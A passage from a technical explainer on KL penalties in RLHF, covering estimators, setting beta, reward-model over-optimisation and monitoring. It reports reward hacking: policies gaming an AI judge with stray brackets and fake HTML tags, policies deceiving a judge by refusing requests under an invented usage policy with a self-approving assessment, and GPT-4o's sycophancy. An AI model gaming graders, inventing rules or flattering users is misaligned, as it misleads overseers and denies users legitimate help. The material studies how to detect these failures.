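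*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which reduces noise by replacing a sampled quantity with its exact average where possible.

### How a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

To apply the penalty, training needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the effect of a small change in the policy's weights. Such a change alters the log ratio of each response, and it also alters how often the policy writes each response. For any estimator $\hat K$ that is correct on average, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

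$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat K] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \hat K] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat K \, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates it while treating the sampled responses as fixed, which gives only the first term. If the developer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, the software treats it as a constant, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses with a large penalty less likely, which gives only the second term.

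For K1, the first term is always zero. The reference policy's weights are fixed, so the gradient of K1 is just the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so any change in the weights that raises some probabilities must lower others by the same total. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of beta. Putting K1 in the reward gives the full correct gradient, because the term it leaves out is zero.

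In the two-token example, suppose a single logit controls the probability of A. Raising it increases the log probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of B at the same rate. Each token appears half the time, so K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, although the true divergence rises at a rate of 0.275. K1 in the reward multiplies each token's rate by its K1 value, which gives the correct average of (0.693 × 0.5 + 0.405 × 0.5) / 2, or 0.275.

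| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient in the example |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.275 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.275 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 |

### What K3 and K2 do

K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but with a different penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that, for a single choice, k3's gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses. This penalty comes entirely from the extra term, $\rho - 1$. Doubling that term would double the strength of the penalty but leave the estimate correct on average.

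Using K3 in the reward is worse. Its gradient equals the correct one minus the gradient of K3 in the loss, and in the example the two nearly cancel. The result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the policy chooses A 10% of the time and the reference policy chooses it 50%. K3 is then 2.39 for A and 0.14 for B, so the larger penalty falls on A and training makes A even rarer. K1 is −1.61 for A, which acts as a bonus and makes A more likely.

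A third estimator, K2, is half the square of the log ratio. It averages 0.161 in the two-token example, which overstates the divergence, but using it in the loss gives exactly the right gradient, 0.275. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2, so that the reported divergence and the penalty are both correct on average. This requires samples from the current policy, since samples from an older version bias K2's gradient.

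One word can lead the policy into unfamiliar text, where later tokens add much more divergence. A loss that handles each token separately misses this effect, even if its gradient at each token is correct. If the penalty is part of the reward instead, each token can be penalised for the divergence that follows it.

How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy is from the reference policy. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced about the same reward at a given divergence, probably because forward and reverse KL are similar when the two policies are close. K1 in the loss did worse. Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger divergence. In that experiment, K3 in the loss made little progress, and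 including the effect on later tokens clearly sped up learning.

### Comparing four configurations in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward came from checking the final answer. They then tested the models on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions.

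| Configuration | Gradient correct on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best test scores |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable, with lower test scores |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |

Training with K1 in the loss was unstable at three of the four betas with Llama. Stable runs with Qwen gave results similar to training without a penalty, as expected from the derivation.

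With beta at 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.2% higher in mathematics and 19.1% higher in the sciences when K1 was in the reward than when K3 was in the loss. Llama's gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%.

A further experiment supports the idea that the gradient is responsible. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct even for K3. At a beta of 0.1, using either K1 or K3 in both places beat using K3 in the loss alone, and K3 in both places gave the best scores in the sciences.

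However, the comparison holds beta constant but not the divergence. Higher betas lowered scores in these experiments, so K1 in the reward could have scored better partly because it restrained the policy less. Tang and Munos compared policies at equal divergence and found little difference, though they trained with a much weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues also measured the policies' forward KL divergence and the randomness of their outputs, but neither measure explained the gap in performance.

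All of these rewards were verifiable, so the test scores don't show which configuration best protects a policy from a reward model's mistakes, although the algebra applies equally to a learned reward. InstructGPT and the 2019 OpenAI project both put K1 in the reward, and GRPO later popularised K3 in the loss. Training libraries offer both placements, so developers who reuse a published beta should check which one it was meant for.

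### Setting beta

The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by beta, so the first step is to fix the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's responses.

When the KL penalty is in the loss, GRPO changes the penalty's effective strength from prompt to prompt, because it divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation but not the penalty. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when 1% are, so the penalty is five times weaker relative to the original reward on the harder prompt.

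The next step is to train with several betas spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, annotators gave poor ratings to policies trained with a beta of 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the final models used 0.02.

| Project | Reward | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Learned | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Learned | 0.03 |
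| InstructGPT | Learned | 0.02 |
| Malik and colleagues, Tulu 3 | Learned | 0.05 |
| Shah and colleagues, number puzzles | Verifiable | 0.005 |
| Tang and Munos, mathematics | Verifiable | 0.001 |

These values are starting points for a search, because the rewards have different scales and the projects apply the penalty in different places. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable rewards and treats a beta of 1 as a stress test.

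For each run, the developer should record the KL divergence, the response length and the quality of responses to held-out prompts, as judged by people or by a model unrelated to the reward model. Length matters because the divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 10 nats averages about 0.42 nats per token in a 24-token response but 0.01 in a 1,000-token one.

The test runs should also be as long as the planned one. Ziegler and colleagues used a task with a known reward to calculate the highest possible reward at each level of divergence. After two million samples, their policies still earned well below that maximum, and longer training closed most of the gap. A beta that looks safe in a short run may therefore allow much more drift in a long one.

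The choice of penalty strength also depends on what the reward leaves out. In one of the 2019 tasks, annotators picked the happiest continuation of a story. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so a weak penalty could have led to incoherent or off-topic text even if the reward model had predicted the annotators' choices perfectly.

### Aiming for a chosen divergence

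Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted beta during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

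If the target is 6 nats and the policy's divergence has reached 9, the relative error is 0.5. The formula limits this to 0.2, so beta rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, beta doubles after about 35 updates. When the divergence is below the target, beta falls in the same way. The researchers used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive writing, both with 24-token responses.

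Adjusting beta makes runs easier to compare, but the developer still has to find a good KL target by checking response quality. The adjustment can also come too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive beta drifted so far that the penalty dominated the reward, which then fell partway through the run.

A limit on the final divergence can serve as a further check. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting betas between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded runs that ended above 20 nats, because runs with larger divergences tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. That threshold comes from one project and would need adjusting for longer responses.

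### Resetting the reference policy

In a long training run, the KL penalty can keep a policy from changing further while it is still improving. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. This resets the divergence to zero, so the policy can move further.

If training reaches the optimal policy in each round before the reference is reset, the first round multiplies the original reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again, which gives $\exp(2r/\beta)$ in total. After $k$ rounds the policy is the same as after one round with a beta of $\beta/k$, so the total drift has no fixed limit, even if each round changes the policy only slightly. In the earlier three-response example, ten rounds at a beta of 5 would lead to the same policy as one round at 0.5, whose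 true reward was lower than the original reference policy's.

Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and resets sometimes do better than a lower beta. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often that reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

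| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

No fixed beta matched the result with resets for Pythia 1B. The researchers found it important to continue each round after the reward had levelled off. During this phase, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

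The advantage did not carry over to a broader set of instructions. On those instructions, resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference policy. A developer who uses resets should keep measuring divergence from the original reference policy, because the divergence in the current round does not show the total drift.

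### Mixing in pretraining data

Raising beta can reduce reward without fully preserving a model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several standard tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. OpenAI tried to prevent this in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising beta. Even at a beta of 2, 100 times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell considerably.

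The extra term in InstructGPT's objective, which rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, worked better:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more reversed the losses on these tests with only a small fall in reward. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 for models of all sizes and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning samples. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

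| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining data | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The pretraining data probably helped because it covered many kinds of text beyond the training prompts. But doubling the length of training pushed the smaller model's scores on both tests slightly below GPT-3's again. OpenAI also kept the KL penalty because the pretraining term does not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

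### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers stopped using the penalty in 2025 for tasks with verifiable rewards. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO, an open reinforcement-learning system, omits it so that the policy can explore further and training needs less memory. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while Kimi's kept it to make training more stable.

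The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when the reward comes from an accurate check instead of a reward model. The policy then has no reward model's mistakes to exploit, and it may need to move far from its starting point to learn to solve hard problems. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, it did best without a penalty.

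Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty for three kinds of reward. The figures are win rates against reference responses for the general instructions, and the share of test problems solved for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
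| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty held back the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. The learned reward came from an AI judge, a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. With this reward, the penalty helped at every size. Without it, policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy solved almost no problems by the end. A known correct answer therefore does not make the penalty unnecessary, because the policy may still exploit the grader.

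The penalty can also stabilise training when the samples are out of date. Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, so the responses come from a version several updates old. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with out-of-date samples, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty it tested used a beta of 0.04 and measured divergence from the recent policy that generated the samples, so it limited each round of updates rather than the total drift.

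A stronger KL penalty does not always prevent reinforcement learning from making a model worse. *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can move to a target viewpoint, reports a success rate of 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO then reduced it to 15.0% with a beta of 0.05 and to 9.4% with a beta of 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the decline, but skipping GRPO would have been better than either setting.

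Use of the KL penalty still varied in 2026. Lambert says that most RLHF implementations penalise divergence from a reference policy. The coding project *SWE-Critix* does so even with a verifiable reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the policy and the reference policy would not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs available.

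## Detecting over-optimisation of the reward model

A policy that over-optimises its reward model keeps gaining proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The training curves still look healthy, so a developer needs another measure of quality to detect the problem.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human judgements to detect over-optimisation. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting policy than others. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved slightly from the starting policy produced better summaries than it did. As policies moved further, the annotators' ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. The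 furthest policies had diverged from the starting policy by about 250 nats.

Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, because the fault lies in the reward itself. Testing on held-out prompts would therefore reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation.

### Fitting curves to the rise and fall

Human comparisons are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against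 each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. Because the gold model could score any response, they could plot the "true" reward at every stage.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both start at zero, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data, with different values for the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in nearly all of these runs. They chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

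The true reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peaks are at

$$d_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Substituting these back gives peak rewards of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ and $\beta \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$. The coefficients in this table are illustrative, not values from the paper.

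| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | α = 0.6, β = 0.12 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 54.6 nats |
| True reward at the peak | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| True reward at a quarter of that KL | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| True reward at four times that KL | 0 | 0.91 |

The best-of-n peak here corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt by the usual formula. Whatever the coefficients, the reinforcement-learning curve gives 85% of its peak reward at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, but only 61% at four times that divergence. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less reward than overshooting by the same factor.

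The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it scored a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

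### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Random noise in the proxy reward is one cause. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy rewards also selects for lucky noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

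$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of the gain is real. Such noise slows the rise in true reward but cannot reverse it, although errors with heavier tails can behave differently.

The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better among the responses that annotators compared, and the reward model may keep giving higher scores for length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

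### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. The peak can be very sensitive to $\beta$. In the illustrative case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak reward to 3.0 and moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one didn't help, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

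Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Raising $K$ far beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats, up to a constant factor.

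They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ itself explained only 57%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they do not show what limit would suit a policy trained with PPO.

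Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be much too low or too high for the other. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model can also delay the fall. If a policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. In the illustrative case, two rounds would add 1.0 and four would add 2.0, so each further gain of 1.0 requires doubling the number of rounds. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total. *Reward Hacking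 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, a penalty increased the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, and stopping an unpenalised run early could give the same gold reward. The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), for which they had mostly used PPO's defaults.

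*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the two procedures must produce different policies, because the penalised policies earned more proxy reward. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the equivalence should fail for a very good proxy, since a policy that scored higher under the proxy would then also score higher under the gold model. A reply suggested that heavily penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence, and that the extra steps may exploit the proxy further. It added that the result had recurred in other environments but not with some other hyperparameters.

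Later evidence mostly supports the view that the KL penalty adds little protection against over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting policy, but few experiments test this directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that adding a penalty did not improve their policies, and trained without one. Lambert disagrees, arguing that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence but needs more training steps.

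In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, policies trained on a learned reward did better with a penalty than without one. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, since a penalty can help just by limiting how far the policy is optimised.

The KL penalty can also limit useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied verifiable rewards that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, raising the penalty's beta to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the policy near the base model's mix of right and wrong answers, which training would otherwise have improved.

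A developer can therefore use the KL penalty to control how far the policy moves, but still has to measure whether the resulting responses are good.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

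$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the reference policy, and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms over-optimise too. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the original ones. As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed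 best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO over-optimised less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the fall.

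DPO can over-optimise because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset and leaves the rest largely unconstrained, whereas in ordinary RLHF the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest for any policy that gives A and B equal probabilities. That includes a policy that gives each of them half the time, but also one that gives C 99% of the time and A and B 0.5% each, even though nobody has judged C.

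Training statistics do not reveal over-optimisation in DPO. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and how accurately a policy's implied rewards ranked preference pairs. A developer using DPO therefore has to generate responses from several checkpoints, starting well before the end of the first epoch, and compare them.

### Over-optimisation with recent judges

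The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and reward models that output a single number, but the same rise and fall appears with newer systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Policies trained with judges that gave a score directly earned ever higher proxy rewards while their gold scores fell.

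When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores stayed high because the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. The policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. This worked even though the gold judge's instructions contained a rule against responses designed to win high scores. With the same strategy, a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. It ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

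Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different ranking of judges. They trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares new pairs of responses from the current policy. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight settings.

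Differences in how the judges were trained may explain the disagreement. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and found this step essential. Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for reaching the right verdict.

Larger policies also began to decline earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter policy's peaked around step 320. Smaller policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference, but they measured optimisation by KL divergence, not training steps. In a separate test with a direct judge, weakening DPO's constraint raised the peak gold rating, so it is also possible to stop too early.

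Stories again received high gold ratings despite a flaw. In one of the better runs, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. When a different, larger model compared policies trained with the two kinds of judge, its choice matched the gold judge's in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a fault can pass several checks when they have similar blind spots. The update combined a new reward signal from users' clicks with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the error to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

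OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally gave good results, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

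The best warning came from expert testers who knew how the model should behave. Some said that the model felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear two days after the release. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap, then withdrew the update.

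OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, including those suggested by testers' impressions when the metrics look good. It planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI published no reward or KL curves for the update, so we cannot tell whether the true reward rose before it fell. Changing the mix of reward signals may have caused the problem without unusually heavy optimisation.

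### A monitoring procedure

The cheapest way to check continuously for over-optimisation is to score the policy with a second reward model that is not used to train it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each part. They optimised the policy against one and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. Two models trained on halves of the same dataset will share many errors, so it is better to use different data and a different base model for the second. Even then, a rising second score is weak evidence of quality, because the policies in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

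People therefore need to compare responses during the run. The fitted curves depend on the square root of KL divergence, so it makes sense to space the checks evenly on that scale, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. Long responses may need wider spacing. At each check, annotators compare the new checkpoint with the best earlier one on 400 held-out prompts, without knowing which is which. Each check has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and five checks require 2,000 comparisons.

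Some further comparisons should be between two responses from the current policy, to show whether the reward model can still tell good responses from bad ones. If its accuracy has fallen to about 50%, more training on its scores is unlikely to help. If its accuracy is below 50%, more training will probably do harm.

Style often changes before average ratings drop. The developer can track response length, repeated openings and the share of responses with each unwanted habit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this throughout training and adds a penalty when a new habit appears. In 200-step runs, it added a penalty for "pre-emptive insight attribution" in clinical counselling at step 5 and one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" in creative writing at step 10. Automatic counts only find habits someone has thought to look for, so people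 should also read a random sample of responses at each check.

The developer should write down the stopping rule before the run starts, because a rising proxy reward makes it tempting to continue. A reasonable rule is to stop if annotators choose the new checkpoint less than 45% of the time, or if two checks in a row show no clear improvement. A falling second score or a sudden change in style should trigger an early human check. A serious objection from an experienced tester should block release, whatever the averages are.

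After stopping training, the developer goes back to the checkpoint that people rated best. If two checkpoints have similar ratings, the one with the smaller KL divergence from the reference policy is safer, because training past the point of peak quality does more harm than stopping before it. The developer then needs to compare the chosen checkpoint with the reference policy on new prompts.

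## When the KL penalty fails, and what can replace or support it

The KL penalty is based on average drift from the reference policy, so it can stay small even when the policy gives a few bad responses far more often than before. In the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation, the penalty also produced no more true reward than stopping training early. Developers can also use a penalty that penalises rare, large shifts more heavily, or work on the reward itself.

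### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million answers, and training makes it a thousand times likelier. If the other responses shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is

$$0.001 \times \log 1000 + 0.999 \times \log\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

The log ratio for the harmful response is large, at 6.9, but its weight in the KL average is only 0.001. With InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the penalty is 0.00012. The change increases the training objective if the reward model scores the response more than about 0.12 above the average score. A model that answers a million such prompts a day would go from giving the response about once a day to about a thousand times a day.

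### Heavy-tailed reward errors

How much a policy can gain this way depends on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

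If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies gain as much proxy reward as one likes at almost no KL divergence. To build one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above it to $m/t$. These responses score more than $t$, so they add roughly $m$ or more to the average. If $Q(t)$ is the reference policy's probability of exceeding $t$, the divergence is about

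$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{m/t}{Q(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log Q(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the divergence needed to gain about 10 or more for a power-law tail with $Q(t) = t^{-3}$ and an exponential tail with $Q(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
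| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

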